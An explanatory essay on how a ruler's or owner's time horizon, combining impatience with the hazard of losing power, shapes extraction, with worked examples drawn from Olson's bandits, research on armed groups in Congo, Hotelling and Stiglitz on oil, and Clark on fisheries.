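# How time horizons shape extraction by dominant actors, and whether extraction can last across generations

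## What do extraction, dominance and a time horizon mean?

Extraction means using power over other people to take income or assets from them worth more than what the taker gives in return. Conquerors, slave-owners, colonial companies and monopolists have all relied on it, some briefly and some for centuries. How much they take depends partly on how long they expect to be able to keep taking.

Suppose an armed band seizes a valley where herders keep 150 cattle. The chief can sell the whole herd for one silver coin a head and leave with 150 coins. Or he can stay and live off the herd's growth. Births exceed deaths by 15 a year, so if he takes ten cattle and lets the herders eat or sell the other five, he gets ten coins a year for as long as he holds the valley. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) called the plunderer who moves on a roving bandit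 and the one who settles a stationary bandit. He thought the stationary bandit was more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf preying on elk, the usual comparison. Both of the chief's options still count as extraction, because even the rancher keeps cattle for what he can get out of them.

### Extraction and ordinary taxation

A compulsory payment is extraction only to the extent that it exceeds the cost of the services it funds. If the chief spends four of his ten coins each year on patrols that keep other raiders out, the remaining six are extraction. Most taxes under autocrats combine payment for services with extraction. Olson expects a self-interested autocrat to spend part of his revenue on public goods, such as peace and order, and to set tax rates "far higher" than those goods require, because he keeps the difference.

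The definition depends on how one values the service. Olson stresses that people gain enormously from order when the alternative is anarchy, and the herders might well give up all ten cattle rather than face new raiders every spring. If protection is worth whatever they would pay for it, even a harsh ruler hardly extracts at all. It is better to value protection at what it costs to provide. That cost is not always easy to establish, since the same soldiers may guard the valley and hold down the people in it. Olson attributes most of the social cost of autocrats to their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains, and rather little of it to palaces.

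Elections do not rule out extraction. In Olson's simplest model of a two-party democracy, a winning majority also taxes everyone else for its own benefit, though at a lower rate than an autocrat would choose. The losers still have courts, free speech and another election, which raises the question of whether the majority is dominant.

### Dominant actors and extractive institutions

A dominant actor is a person, group, firm or machine that takes from others who cannot easily resist or leave it. By Olson's definition, no judge or rival in the society can overrule an autocrat. Large numbers alone do not enable victims to resist. In a society of a million people, someone who joins a revolt bears all of his own risk but gets only about a millionth of the gain, so most people stay at home.

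Leaving is easier for some than for others. Olson notes that capital often flees from dictatorships to stable democracies. A farmer cannot move a field, so a ruler may dominate a country's farmers while its bankers escape. A firm can similarly dominate its customers without force if it is the only seller of something they need.

Extraction can happen without institutions, as when a bandit steals. Extractive institutions are rules that let a narrow group take income from the rest and keep the power to do so. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, popularized the term. *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), their study of former European colonies, describes such institutions as concentrating power in a small elite and exposing the majority to a high risk of expropriation. It contrasts them with institutions that secure property for a broad cross-section of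 society. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, Acemoglu says that extractive institutions "do not develop by mistake" and that powerful people design them to benefit a few.

Measuring them is harder than defining them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) states that economists have no commonly accepted way to conceptualise economic institutions, and therefore no commonly accepted way to measure them. Acemoglu and colleagues use scores for protection against expropriation and for constraints on the head of government. These scores are useful but can obscure why property is unsafe. It may be unsafe because one family owns the state or because nobody controls the territory, and only the first case involves extractive institutions in the sense used here.

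### The parts of a time horizon

A time horizon is how far ahead an actor weighs its own gains and losses when making decisions. It depends on the actor's impatience, its chance of losing power, and its concern for whoever comes next.

Impatience is a preference for having things sooner. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which an actor values gains less just because they come later. At a ρ of 2%, an actor values 102 coins guaranteed next year the same as 100 coins today.

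The hazard of losing power, h, is the yearly chance of death, overthrow or displacement. The chief may care about next year as much as this one and still have a reason to sell the herd now, because someone else may get next year's calves.

Concern for a successor lengthens the chief's time horizon. If his son will inherit the valley, and the chief cares what becomes of him, then calves born after the chief's death still matter to the chief. This weakens the effect of expecting to die, but does little to weaken the effect of expecting to be overthrown, because an enemy would then get the herd. Olson names both an insecure hold on power and the lack of an heir as reasons a dictator might take a short view.

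*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting across biology, economics and machine learning. It treats impatience (ρ) and hazard (h) as separate sources of discounting whose rates add up to the effective discount rate, ρ + h. The higher this rate, the shorter the horizon. Under the paper's rule, a decision-maker should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect once it no longer does. The chief's herd is worth 150 coins and brings in ten a year, a return of about 6.7%. He should keep the herd if his ρ + h is below that figure and sell it if his ρ + h is above.

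A patient person in an insecure post behaves like an impatient one. Suppose one chief has a ρ of 2% and faces an 8% yearly chance of overthrow, while another has a ρ of 10% and nobody can remove him. Both have an effective rate of 10%, and both sell their herds. An observer could not tell from the sales which chief was impatient. Without the threat of overthrow, the patient chief would keep his herd, but the impatient chief would still sell.

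A seizure also doesn't prove that the horizon was short. Tannira and Bettencourt note that a slower-growing reward produces the same behaviour as heavier discounting. Suppose drought cuts the chief's share to five coins a year while the herd still sells for 150. His return falls to 3.3%, so even a fairly secure and patient man with an effective rate of 5% will now sell.

### What a steady income is worth

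Present value is the sum today that an actor would accept in place of a stream of later income. For a steady yearly income y, the calculation is short. Income due t years from now is worth y × e^(−ρt) today if it is certain to arrive. The chance that the ruler is still there to collect it is e^(−ht). Multiplying the two gives y × e^(−(ρ+h)t), and adding this up over all future time gives

present value = y / (ρ + h).

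Biologists derive the same expression for the value of reproduction. In the life-history model that Tannira and Bettencourt describe, a steady rate of reproduction m is worth m / (r + μ), where μ is the death rate and r is the population's growth rate. Growth lowers the value of later offspring because each one is a smaller share of a larger population.

For the chief, y is 10. With ρ at 2%, everything depends on the hazard:

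| Yearly hazard h | Effective rate ρ + h | Present value of 10 a year | Expected further years in power | Better choice if the herd sells for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 500 | no limit | leave it |
| 3% | 5% | 200 | about 33 | leave it |
| 8% | 10% | 100 | 12.5 | sell it |

The break-even hazard is about 4.7%. The first three percentage points of hazard lower the value by 300 coins, and the next five lower it by only another 100. A patient ruler also loses more from insecurity than an impatient one. At a ρ of 10%, raising the hazard from zero to 3% lowers the value only from 100 coins to about 77.

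The column of expected years is calculated from the hazard alone. With a constant yearly hazard h, a ruler can expect to stay in power for another 1/h years, however long they have already ruled. Actual times vary widely around this average. At 8%, the chief can expect another 12.5 years but has an even chance of losing power in under nine.

A hazard is also different from a known date of departure. Suppose the chief is certain to leave in exactly 12.5 years. At a ρ of 2%, the ten coins a year he collects until then are worth about 111 today, and selling the herd on his last day adds about 117 in today's money. Together these exceed the 150 he would get by selling now, so he waits and sells the whole herd on his last day. Under an 8% hazard he also expects to stay 12.5 years on average, but he doesn't know which day will be his last, so he sells at once.

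The formula holds income, impatience and hazard constant, and it treats losing power as no worse than losing the income. It also takes h as given, although heavy extraction may itself provoke revolt. Rulers seldom know their own hazard. A chief who thinks it equally likely that his hazard is zero or 8% should value his income at 300, the average of 500 and 100. Using the average hazard of 4% would give only 167. The two values differ because the distant future matters mainly if he turns out to be safe. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general result that a spread of possible hazards makes the discount rate fall with delay. The 2% for impatience is also a simplifying assumption. Tannira and Bettencourt report that measured discount rates are a poor guide to what people do outside the laboratory.

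Models that proceed year by year, or round by round, use a discount factor instead of a rate. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor puts on next period's gain relative to the same gain now:

δ = (1 − h) / (1 + ρ).

Here h is the chance of losing power within the period. The numerator is the chance of still holding power, and the denominator adjusts for impatience. With ρ at 2%, δ is about 0.98 when h is zero, 0.95 when h is 3% and 0.90 when h is 8%. Ten coins a year, starting a year from now, are then worth 500, 194 and 92 coins today, close to the figures in the table.

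The same factor appears in reinforcement learning, which trains machine agents by reward. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers in that field often interpret it as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. But designers usually choose its value for computational convenience, so an artificial agent's horizon may not reflect any risk that the interaction will end.

### What can persist

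When people say that extraction lasted for centuries, they may mean that an arrangement such as tribute, forced labour or a monopoly lasted, that the same group kept benefiting, or that the damage remained. Any one of these can last without the others.

An arrangement can outlast its beneficiaries. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how European colonisers, where they found large and fairly prosperous populations, could tax them by taking over existing tax and tribute systems, so the tribute continued but went to different people. Olson similarly observes that an autocrat's replacement is often another stationary bandit. Beneficiaries can also outlast an arrangement. A landed family might free its serfs, rent the same fields to the same households, and still be rich a century later.

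An extractive arrangement can last even when the elite is far-sighted, because patience alone does not resolve the distrust between the elite and the people. The Nobel organisation's *Popular information* (2024) says that inclusive institutions would benefit everyone in the long term, and attributes the failure to adopt them to promises that neither side can trust. The people doubt that an elite left in power would keep to its reforms, and the elite doubts that anyone would compensate it after it stepped down.

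Damage can outlast both the extractive arrangement and the dominant group. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, among former European colonies, places that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor today, long after the colonial governments have gone. They attribute this reversal to extractive institutions and date it to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when societies with secure property industrialized and the others did not. If they are right, much of the damage was growth that never happened. They also acknowledge that the reversal may be due more to good institutions arising in initially poor places than to worse ones in initially rich places. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences accepts that colonial institutions had a major effect on later prosperity but says the exact size of the effect is difficult to quantify.

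## Why would a ruler who expects to stay take less?

A ruler who expects to stay takes less each year because heavy taking now leaves him less to take later. Olson reaches this conclusion by assuming that rulers care only about their own income.

Olson wanted to know why most large societies have avoided anarchy. He came across an answer while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords each conquered a territory, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money. Feng also used his army against bandits unusually often, and defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because Feng had no better right to their money than White Wolf did and, unlike White Wolf, he stayed to keep taking it.

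The two kinds of theft affect production differently. Where many bandits roam, a farmer who grows a surplus loses it to whoever arrives first, so he grows little. No bandit gains by sparing him, because the next one will take whatever the first one leaves. Suppose a farm produces grain worth 20 coins and bandits take grain worth 15. Suppose one bandit then drives off the others and announces that he will take a third of every harvest. The farmer can count on keeping the rest, so he clears more land and produces grain worth 90. The bandit collects 30 instead of 15, and the farmer keeps 60 instead of 5.

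The bandit gains from taking less only if he has a monopoly on theft. If other raiders also robbed the farm, the farmer would have no reason to clear the land. The monopoly also gives the bandit a reason to forbid murder and maiming, which reduce his tax revenue. Olson believes that most governments of large populations began this way, and notes that nobody has found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members. The argument about time horizons doesn't depend on this historical claim.

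### How patience lowers the tax rate

Once he has settled, the ruler must choose what share to take. Tax revenue is the tax rate multiplied by what people produce, and people produce less as the rate rises. Raising a low rate brings in more money, but past some point production falls so much that revenue falls too. Olson's autocrat picks the rate at which revenue peaks.

Where the peak lies depends on how long people have had to respond. Suppose a country would produce 100 coins a year without taxes, and produces 100 × (1 − t)^e at a tax rate of t. People keep the share 1 − t of what they make, and e measures how strongly their production responds to that share. Revenue is

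R = 100 × t × (1 − t)^e.

It stops rising when 1 − t = e × t, so the peak is at

t = 1 / (1 + e).

In the first year after a tax rise, production hardly changes because the crops are already planted and the workshops already built. If e, the elasticity of output with respect to the share people keep, is 0.25, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 80%. Over the following years, people leave ditches unrepaired, plant no fruit trees and send their sons to work elsewhere. If e rises to 1, the peak falls to 50%. These values are only illustrations, but e generally rises over time because people can do more to avoid a tax in ten years than in one.

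| Tax rate | Yearly revenue before people adjust (e = 0.25) | Yearly revenue after they adjust (e = 1) | What people keep after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 42 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 53 | 16 | 4 |

A ruler who will be gone next year wants the 80% rate, because it brings him 53 coins instead of the 42 he would get at 50%, and somebody else will inherit the ruined farms. A ruler who expects to stay for good wants the 50% rate, because once people adjust, the 80% rate would bring him nine fewer coins every year.

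For rulers in between, the choice depends on the effective discount rate, ρ + h, and on how fast people adjust. Suppose production holds up for five years and then drops all at once, and the ruler must pick one of the two rates and keep it. He prefers 80% if his effective rate is above about 11.6%. With a ρ of 2%, that means a yearly hazard above 9.6%, or an expected stay of less than about ten years. If people take ten years to adjust, the break-even hazard falls to about 3.8%, or an expected stay of about 26 years. So even a fairly secure ruler can overtax if the damage takes long enough to appear.

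Patience lowers the rate only to the level that brings in the most revenue in the long run. A perfectly patient ruler with no fear of losing power would still choose 50% in this example, and the country would produce half of what it could. Compared with a rate of 25%, he gains about six coins a year and his subjects lose about 31, so each extra coin he collects costs them about five. A longer horizon wouldn't change his choice, because their losses matter to him only when they reduce his revenue.

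Olson thinks that many real autocrats behaved like this. He says the Bourbon kings of France on the eve of the Revolution and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and he believes the later Roman Empire taxed at or above the revenue-maximising rate. He does not estimate where the peak lay in any of these countries. Estimating it would be hard, since a king who collects all he can may be at the long-run peak or well past it.

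### What the ruler spends on his subjects

The ruler takes a share of everything people produce, so he also gains when they produce more. Olson calls this an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in total output so large that its holder loses when output falls. It gives a selfish ruler a reason to pay for roads, irrigation and courts.

A ruler who collects a third of any increase in income recovers a coin spent on roads only if it raises the country's income by at least three coins. He therefore keeps spending until the last coin adds exactly three. This threshold is the reciprocal of his share, so a ruler who collected half would stop at two. His subjects would be better off if he continued until the last coin added only one. A project that costs one coin and adds two benefits the country, but it returns only two thirds of a coin to him, so he doesn't fund it.

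Most public works cost money now and pay off later, which makes the test harder to pass. Suppose an irrigation canal costs 100 coins and permanently raises the country's income by 20 coins a year. The ruler takes a third of that, about 6.7 coins a year. At an effective discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 133 coins to him, so he digs the canal. At 10%, it is worth only 67, so he doesn't. A short horizon therefore harms people even when the ruler seizes nothing and keeps the tax rate the same.

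The same rule shows why a majority that taxes everyone else for its own benefit tends to take less than an autocrat. In Olson's model, an autocrat lives entirely on taxes, while the members of a majority also earn wages and profits, which shrink when taxes discourage production. The autocrat raises the tax rate until a further increase would bring in no more revenue. The majority stops at a lower rate because each increase also reduces its own earnings.

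Martin McGuire and Olson proved this in general in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). They also proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing for itself and taxes only to pay for public goods. In the tax example above, with e at 1, an autocrat chooses a rate of 50%. A majority that earns a third of all market income and keeps all the revenue chooses 25%, and one that earns half or more chooses zero.

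However, a stake in the economy does not replace a long horizon. If the majority that earns a third of market income cared only about the first year, when e is 0.25, it would choose a tax rate of 70%. That is below the 80% that an equally short-sighted autocrat would choose, but far above a patient autocrat's 50%.

Elections don't guarantee a large stake either. Olson points out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, such a group has no reason to stop until society loses a hundred times what the group gains. He therefore declines to conclude that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

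### When a ruler confiscates

Taxes take part of what an asset produces, while confiscation takes the asset itself. According to Olson, a ruler gains by confiscating any asset whose total value exceeds the taxes it would yield over his remaining time in power.

A vineyard worth 100 coins might pay the ruler five a year in tax, a return of 5%. As with the chief's herd, he does better by seizing it if ρ + h is above that return. If ρ is 2%, he seizes it once h, the hazard of losing power, exceeds 3% a year. At a hazard of 3%, a ruler can expect to stay for another 33 years, yet he is already close to the point where he would seize the vineyard.

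The threshold differs from asset to asset. If ρ is 2%, a mill worth 100 coins that pays ten a year is safe until the hazard reaches 8%. A hoard of silver worth 100 coins that pays only one a year is not safe even from a ruler who can never lose power, because he values that yearly coin at 50. Rulers first seize assets that are easy to sell and yield little tax. The vineyard may be worth less to the ruler than to its owner, because the ruler has to find someone to run it. If he can get only 60 coins for it, he won't seize it until the hazard passes about 6.3%.

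Seizing one vineyard also frightens the owners of others. Suppose they plant less, and the ruler loses another two coins a year in tax. The seizure then costs him seven coins a year in total, and the break-even hazard rises from 3% to 5%. This fear protects owners only if the ruler expects to collect the taxes he would lose.

Rulers can confiscate wealth without seizing land. A king who cares only about the next year gains by repudiating his debts, printing money that will later cause inflation, and ceasing to enforce long-term contracts. Olson considers the historical examples almost countless. He adds that war can shorten a ruler's horizon for a single province. A king who is sure of keeping his throne but unsure of keeping a border district has reason to strip that district of its wealth.

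The owners' beliefs matter as much as the ruler's plans. Suppose a ruler faces a hazard of 1% and does not intend to seize anything. If people think his hazard is 6%, they expect to lose their vineyards, so they stop planting new ones. He would gain from promising to leave the vineyards alone, but nobody in the country can hold him to that promise. He then collects the low revenue of a ruler with a short horizon, although his own is long. Olson admits that his basic model is too optimistic because it assumes that the autocrat looks far ahead and that his subjects know he does.

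Olson concludes from this that autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation. A capable dictator may produce very fast growth, but nobody knows who will follow him or how long the successor will last. An agreed heir reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. As evidence, Olson cites research by Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer, who found that European cities grew much faster under less autocratic governments in the medieval and early modern periods. He also says that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has always respected property and contracts.

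Few governments of any kind would meet the standard in the second point over several generations. China has also become a difficult case for Olson since he wrote. Its economy grew rapidly for some four decades after 1978, under a series of leaders whom no court could overrule. One could reasonably reply that none of them was an autocrat in Olson's sense, because for much of that time they shared power and retired on a rough schedule. But this reply narrows the claim to rule by one person, and leaves open how long an organised group of rulers can sustain growth.

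### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Evidence on how bandits settle is scarce, because governments collect most statistics and bandits settle where governments are weak. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and 411 mines in eastern Congo, where armed groups and rogue army units have long taxed and protected people. Surveyors spent a week in each village. They interviewed six to eight households in private, trained local people to compile a yearly record going back to 1995, and compared the two accounts.

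The study uses two surges in mineral prices caused by events outside these villages. In 2000, Sony's new PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, a mineral used to make the console, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006, as investors looked for safe investments.

Coltan is harder for miners to hide than gold. A coltan miner may dig up to 50 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in heavy sacks past anyone who blocks the road. A gold miner usually finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, and can swallow it. If armed groups settle where they can tax, a coltan boom should draw them to the mines, and a gold boom to the villages where miners' families spend the money.

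To test this, Sánchez de la Sierra compared changes over time in places with and without each mineral. He used American prices because armed groups could influence local ones. The results matched the prediction. When the price of coltan doubled, the chance that an armed group held a monopoly of violence at a coltan mine rose by about five percentage points. The chance that a group taxed coltan leaving the mine rose by about four points, as did the chance that a group provided security there. Mines near an airstrip, from which traders could fly coltan out, accounted for the effect.

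When the price of gold doubled, control of the gold mines did not clearly change. In the villages that supplied the mines, the chance that an armed group took control rose by about eight percentage points, and the chance that one provided security there rose by about ten. These groups charged miners for work permits, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the money. The paper describes its coefficients as effects of a doubling, but it measures prices in logarithms, so the coefficients overstate those effects. The figures here are about 30% smaller to correct for this.

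Groups fought for control of the coltan areas as they settled, and in 2000 the share of these areas that came under attack jumped by 65 percentage points. Many of the winners stayed after the price collapsed, and it took three to six years for the coltan mines to return to the level of other areas.

Whether villagers benefited depended on who settled. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in years when a militia from the village or region was in control, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under units of the Congolese army. He found no clear benefit under armed groups from outside the region. Stationary bandits probably choose places that are already doing well, so he also used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw to separate their effect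 on welfare from their choice of location. He again found a gain from militias and no reliable gain from outsiders.

Outside groups taxed and often provided security, but their subjects were no better off for it, which limits Olson's optimism. The theory allows for this, since a stationary bandit may raise output and then take the whole increase. The militias and the army may have taken less because they cared more about the people, or because those people could put pressure on them. Neither explanation has much to do with the time horizon.

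The price shocks changed how much there was to tax, and the study did not measure how long each group expected to stay. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) used the same village data to test the effect of time horizons more directly. They studied the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. By 2009 it ruled most of the villages in one Congolese chiefdom about the size of Rhode Island. It was known for brutality elsewhere, but it taxed these villages, ran courts in most of them and rarely attacked them.

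In March 2009 some 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers began to drive out the FDLR, which retreated into a nearby forest. There were too few soldiers to guard every village, so FDLR fighters could still raid at night for half an hour or so, but they could no longer stay to collect taxes. They had taxed all of these villages in 2008, but taxed only 10% of them in 2011. Before the operation, they pillaged about 9% of the villages a year. Afterwards that share rose by 23 percentage points relative to villages elsewhere. One former fighter told the researchers that groups pillage "because they know they cannot stay".

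Henn and colleagues looked for other explanations. They found no increase in FDLR attempts to conquer territory, and only a small, statistically insignificant increase in attacks meant as punishment. Pillaging did not clearly increase in villages the FDLR held elsewhere, which suggests the group had not become more violent overall.

The result fits the theory well, but it comes from only about 18 villages in a single area. The military operation also both shortened the group's horizon and cut off its income. Fighters who have lost their tax income need food right away, however patient they are, and Henn and colleagues quote a researcher who attributes the attacks to that need. A cleaner test would shorten a group's expected stay while leaving it able to tax in the meantime.

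Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues widened the question in the published version, retitled *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*. They report that plunder did not follow when the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebels to form. A weak government that removes a stationary bandit without being able to replace him can therefore leave people worse off than before.

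### Two governors in New England

In a much older case, the ruler changed while most other things stayed the same. From 1686 to 1689 the English crown ruled Massachusetts and its neighbours as a single Dominion of New England, without an elected assembly. Goldberg's *Bankers, Bandits, and a Folk Theorem* compares the two men who governed it in turn, under essentially the same commission.

Joseph Dudley, who came first, was the son of an early governor of Massachusetts and had bought a good deal of land there. He backed a private bank that would issue notes against mortgages on land, and his council made the notes legal tender even for taxes. Dudley and several of his associates were among the bank's leaders, so they stood to profit from it.

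Sir Edmund Andros replaced him in December 1686. Andros had no land in the colony and brought in friends from New York, which he had governed before. He declared all land titles invalid, so owners had to petition him to confirm them, and he could charge high fees for doing so. In July 1688 he began to prosecute leading landowners, and four days later the bank's founders gave up.

Goldberg argues that Dudley, officially the temporary ruler, could expect a longer future in Massachusetts than Andros, officially the permanent one. Dudley was 39 and could expect to remain near the top of Massachusetts society for decades, and he did stay on as Andros's deputy. Governors whom the Stuart kings sent to the colonies lasted a median of four years. If their risk of leaving office was constant, it was about 17% a year, well above the 3% at which a ruler would seize the vineyard.

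The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two rulers, who differed in more than their horizons. Dudley owned land, so voiding titles would have hurt him even if he had planned to leave within the year. His behaviour may reflect his stake in the colony as much as how long he expected to stay. Goldberg's paper, which he marks as preliminary, also shows a ruler's conduct changing his own risk of losing power. Andros's attack on titles united the colonists against him, and they overthrew him in April 1689, after news arrived that James II had fallen.

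### Rulers who did not maximise revenue

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Stalin and Mao did not maximise revenue. Both held power until they died, so on Olson's account they had good reason to look after the people who produced that revenue. Instead, Stalin's seizures of grain helped cause the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

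A ruler can want revenue without wanting luxury. Olson sees autocrats as wanting armies and prestige, and that appetite has no natural limit. This helps explain why Stalin kept living standards low while the state grew powerful. Olson credits Stalin with a new way of taxing that let Soviet-type governments take a larger share of output than any earlier regime. In later work, Olson explained that the state kept basic wages very low, which acted as a heavy tax on ordinary work, but paid well for extra effort. People then had a reason to work harder even though the state took most of what they produced, so Stalin could take more without a matching fall in production.

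But a taste for armies explains only how a ruler spends his revenue, not why he would starve the people who supply his grain and soldiers. Stalin's horizon may have been shorter than his long rule suggests. He expected a major war, and may have thought that the Soviet Union would not survive unless it industrialised within about ten years. A ruler who believed that would accept heavy losses in the countryside to get factories sooner.

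A ruler who expects to stay may still take too much by mistake. He can choose the revenue-maximising rate only if he knows roughly how much people produce and how they will respond. His long horizon gives him a reason to want accurate information, but a frightened official has little reason to provide it. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Autocrats may be especially prone to this mistake, because the power that lets them tax without resistance also discourages people from bringing them bad news.

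Some of the destruction may also have helped protect the ruler. Killing capable officers and managers reduces output, but a ruler who fears them may accept that loss to lower the risk of losing power.

These explanations save the theory but make it harder to test. If one can always attribute a ruler's behaviour to a hidden fear, a false report or an unusual goal, no behaviour will count against the theory. It makes a firm prediction only where an observer can establish that the ruler felt secure, knew the state of his country and mainly wanted things that revenue could buy, without looking at how much he took. Feng, or a militia at a coltan mine, comes closer to this description than Mao, who wanted to remake rural society. A ruler with that aim may accept lost harvests, and expecting to rule for decades gives him no reason to stop.

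## When does a monopolist use up what it controls?

A company that owns an oilfield or a fishery mostly wants money, so its behaviour is easier to predict than that of a ruler like Mao. Whether it uses up what it owns depends on its effective discount rate, whether the stock grows back, and how its own sales affect the price.

### Oil, which does not grow back

A barrel of oil left in the ground doesn't multiply, so its owner gains by waiting only if it will fetch more later. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how much more it must fetch. Suppose a barrel sells for $60 and costs $10 to pump, leaving a profit of $50. An owner with a discount rate of 4% sells now if he expects a profit of less than $52 next year, and waits if he expects more. If many owners decide to sell now, today's price falls and next year's rises until waiting pays as well as selling. Under Hotelling's rule,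 the price minus the cost of extraction rises at the discount rate.

Tannira and Bettencourt derive the same rule by setting the stock's own growth to zero in their general condition for waiting. Owners with a discount rate of 4% and a 6% yearly chance of losing their fields will wait only if they expect to make a profit of about $55 next year.

Competing owners are each too small to affect the price, but a monopolist lowers it whenever he sells more. Suppose a field holds 60 million barrels that cost nothing to pump, and the owners can sell them this decade or next. In each decade, the price is $100, less $1 for every million barrels sold that decade. At a discount rate of about 4% a year, a dollar next decade is worth two thirds of a dollar now.

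Competing owners sell 44 million barrels now, at $56 each, and 16 million next decade, at $84. Because $84 next decade is worth $56 today, no owner would gain by moving sales from one decade to the other. If a monopolist copied them, the last million barrels he sold now would add only $13 million to his revenue, because selling them would lower the price of all the others. Selling those barrels next decade instead would add $67 million, worth about $45 million today. He does best by selling 34 million barrels now and 26 million next decade.

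Now suppose the owners have only an even chance of still holding the field next decade. They value a dollar of next decade's income at a third of a dollar, and all of them sell faster:

| | Sold this decade if ownership is secure | Sold this decade with an even chance of losing the field |
|---|---|---|
| Competing owners | 44 million barrels | 60 million barrels |
| Monopolist | 34 million barrels | 40 million barrels |

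The insecure monopolist still sells less than the secure competitors. Even if he were certain to lose the field, he would leave 10 million barrels in the ground, because selling more than 50 million would reduce his revenue. The table assumes that nobody can buy oil and store it safely.

Market power doesn't always slow extraction. Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a monopolist extracts at the same rate as competitors would if extraction costs nothing and the elasticity of demand is constant. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2% at any price. The revenue from one more barrel is then always half the price. If the price next decade is one and a half times the price now, the revenue from one more barrel is also one and a half times as high, and the monopolist gains nothing by moving sales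 from one decade to the other. With that demand, both the monopolist and the competitors would sell about 41.5 million of the 60 million barrels now.

A shoe monopolist can make fewer shoes, but the oil monopolist has the same 60 million barrels to sell as the competitors do, so he can gain only by changing when he sells them.

Stiglitz thinks that real conditions usually make a monopolist extract more slowly than competing firms would. Waiting postpones the cost of pumping oil, which matters more to the monopolist because that cost takes a larger share of what an extra barrel earns him. He also waits if he expects buyers to become more sensitive to price as substitutes appear. If he expects them to become less sensitive, he would rather sell quickly now and charge a high price later. But the price would then rise faster than the interest rate, and if storage were cheap, traders could undo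 his plan by buying oil now and storing it to sell at a profit. *Monopoly exploitation of an exhaustible resource*, also from 1976, describes other cases in which a monopolist uses up a resource faster than is best for society.

Slower extraction isn't necessarily a benefit. Today's buyers pay more and later buyers pay less, and Stiglitz calculates that ending the monopoly would let today's buyers compensate the later ones and still come out ahead. A large company may not be patient either. Stiglitz points out that oil companies that saw a serious risk of nationalisation would have pumped too fast.

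### Fish, which do

A fish stock can supply a catch every year as long as fishers leave enough fish to breed. Where anyone may fish, nobody has a reason to leave any, just as no roving bandit had a reason to spare a farm. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 that boats keep joining such a fishery until the catch only just covers the cost of catching it.

An example needs a rule for how fish multiply. Biologists often assume logistic growth, in which a population N grows each year by

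r × N × (1 − N/K).

K is the capacity, the largest population the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when the population is very small. Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 10%. A stock of 1,000 tonnes doesn't grow, and growth peaks at 25 tonnes a year when the stock is 500 tonnes.

Suppose also that a tonne of fish sells for one coin. Catching a tonne costs half a coin when there are 600 tonnes in the water and a whole coin when there are 300, because the boats have to search for twice as long. Under open access, boats keep coming until only 300 tonnes remain. They then land 21 tonnes a year and make no profit. A sole owner with a discount rate of 2% would keep twice as many fish in the water, 600 tonnes, and still land more, 24 tonnes a year, for a yearly profit of 12 coins.

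Gordon's model could not settle whether a fishery is safe once somebody owns it. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* explains that the model was static and left out investment. An owner who thinks about investment will compare the fish with other uses for his money.

In 1973, the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark found that a sole owner may earn the most by exterminating a population if it is profitable to catch even the last few animals and the owner's discount rate is far enough above the population's maximum growth rate. Clark was thinking of blue whales, which breed so slowly that a whaling company might earn more by killing them all and investing the proceeds.

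The reasoning is simplest when catching costs nothing. If the owner leaves one more tonne in the water, yearly growth rises by r × (1 − 2N/K) tonnes. He leaves more fish as long as this return exceeds his discount rate, and stops when the two are equal. The best stock is therefore

N = (K/2) × (1 − ρ/r).

The best stock is 40% of capacity at a ρ of 2%, 10% at 8%, and zero at 10% or more. The hazard is added to ρ, so a patient owner with a ρ of 2% catches every fish once his yearly hazard reaches 8%. The last column of the table shows the costly case, using the catching costs from the example above.

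| Effective discount rate | Best stock if catching is free (tonnes) | Yearly catch from that stock (tonnes) | Best stock if scarce fish cost more to catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 25 | 650 |
| 2% | 400 | 24 | 600 |
| 8% | 100 | 9 | about 490 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | about 470 |

If fishing costs nothing, even a perfectly patient owner keeps only half the fish the sea could hold. He has no reason to keep more, because a stock of that size gives the largest catch he can take permanently, much as Olson's ruler, if patient, sets the tax rate that maximises revenue.

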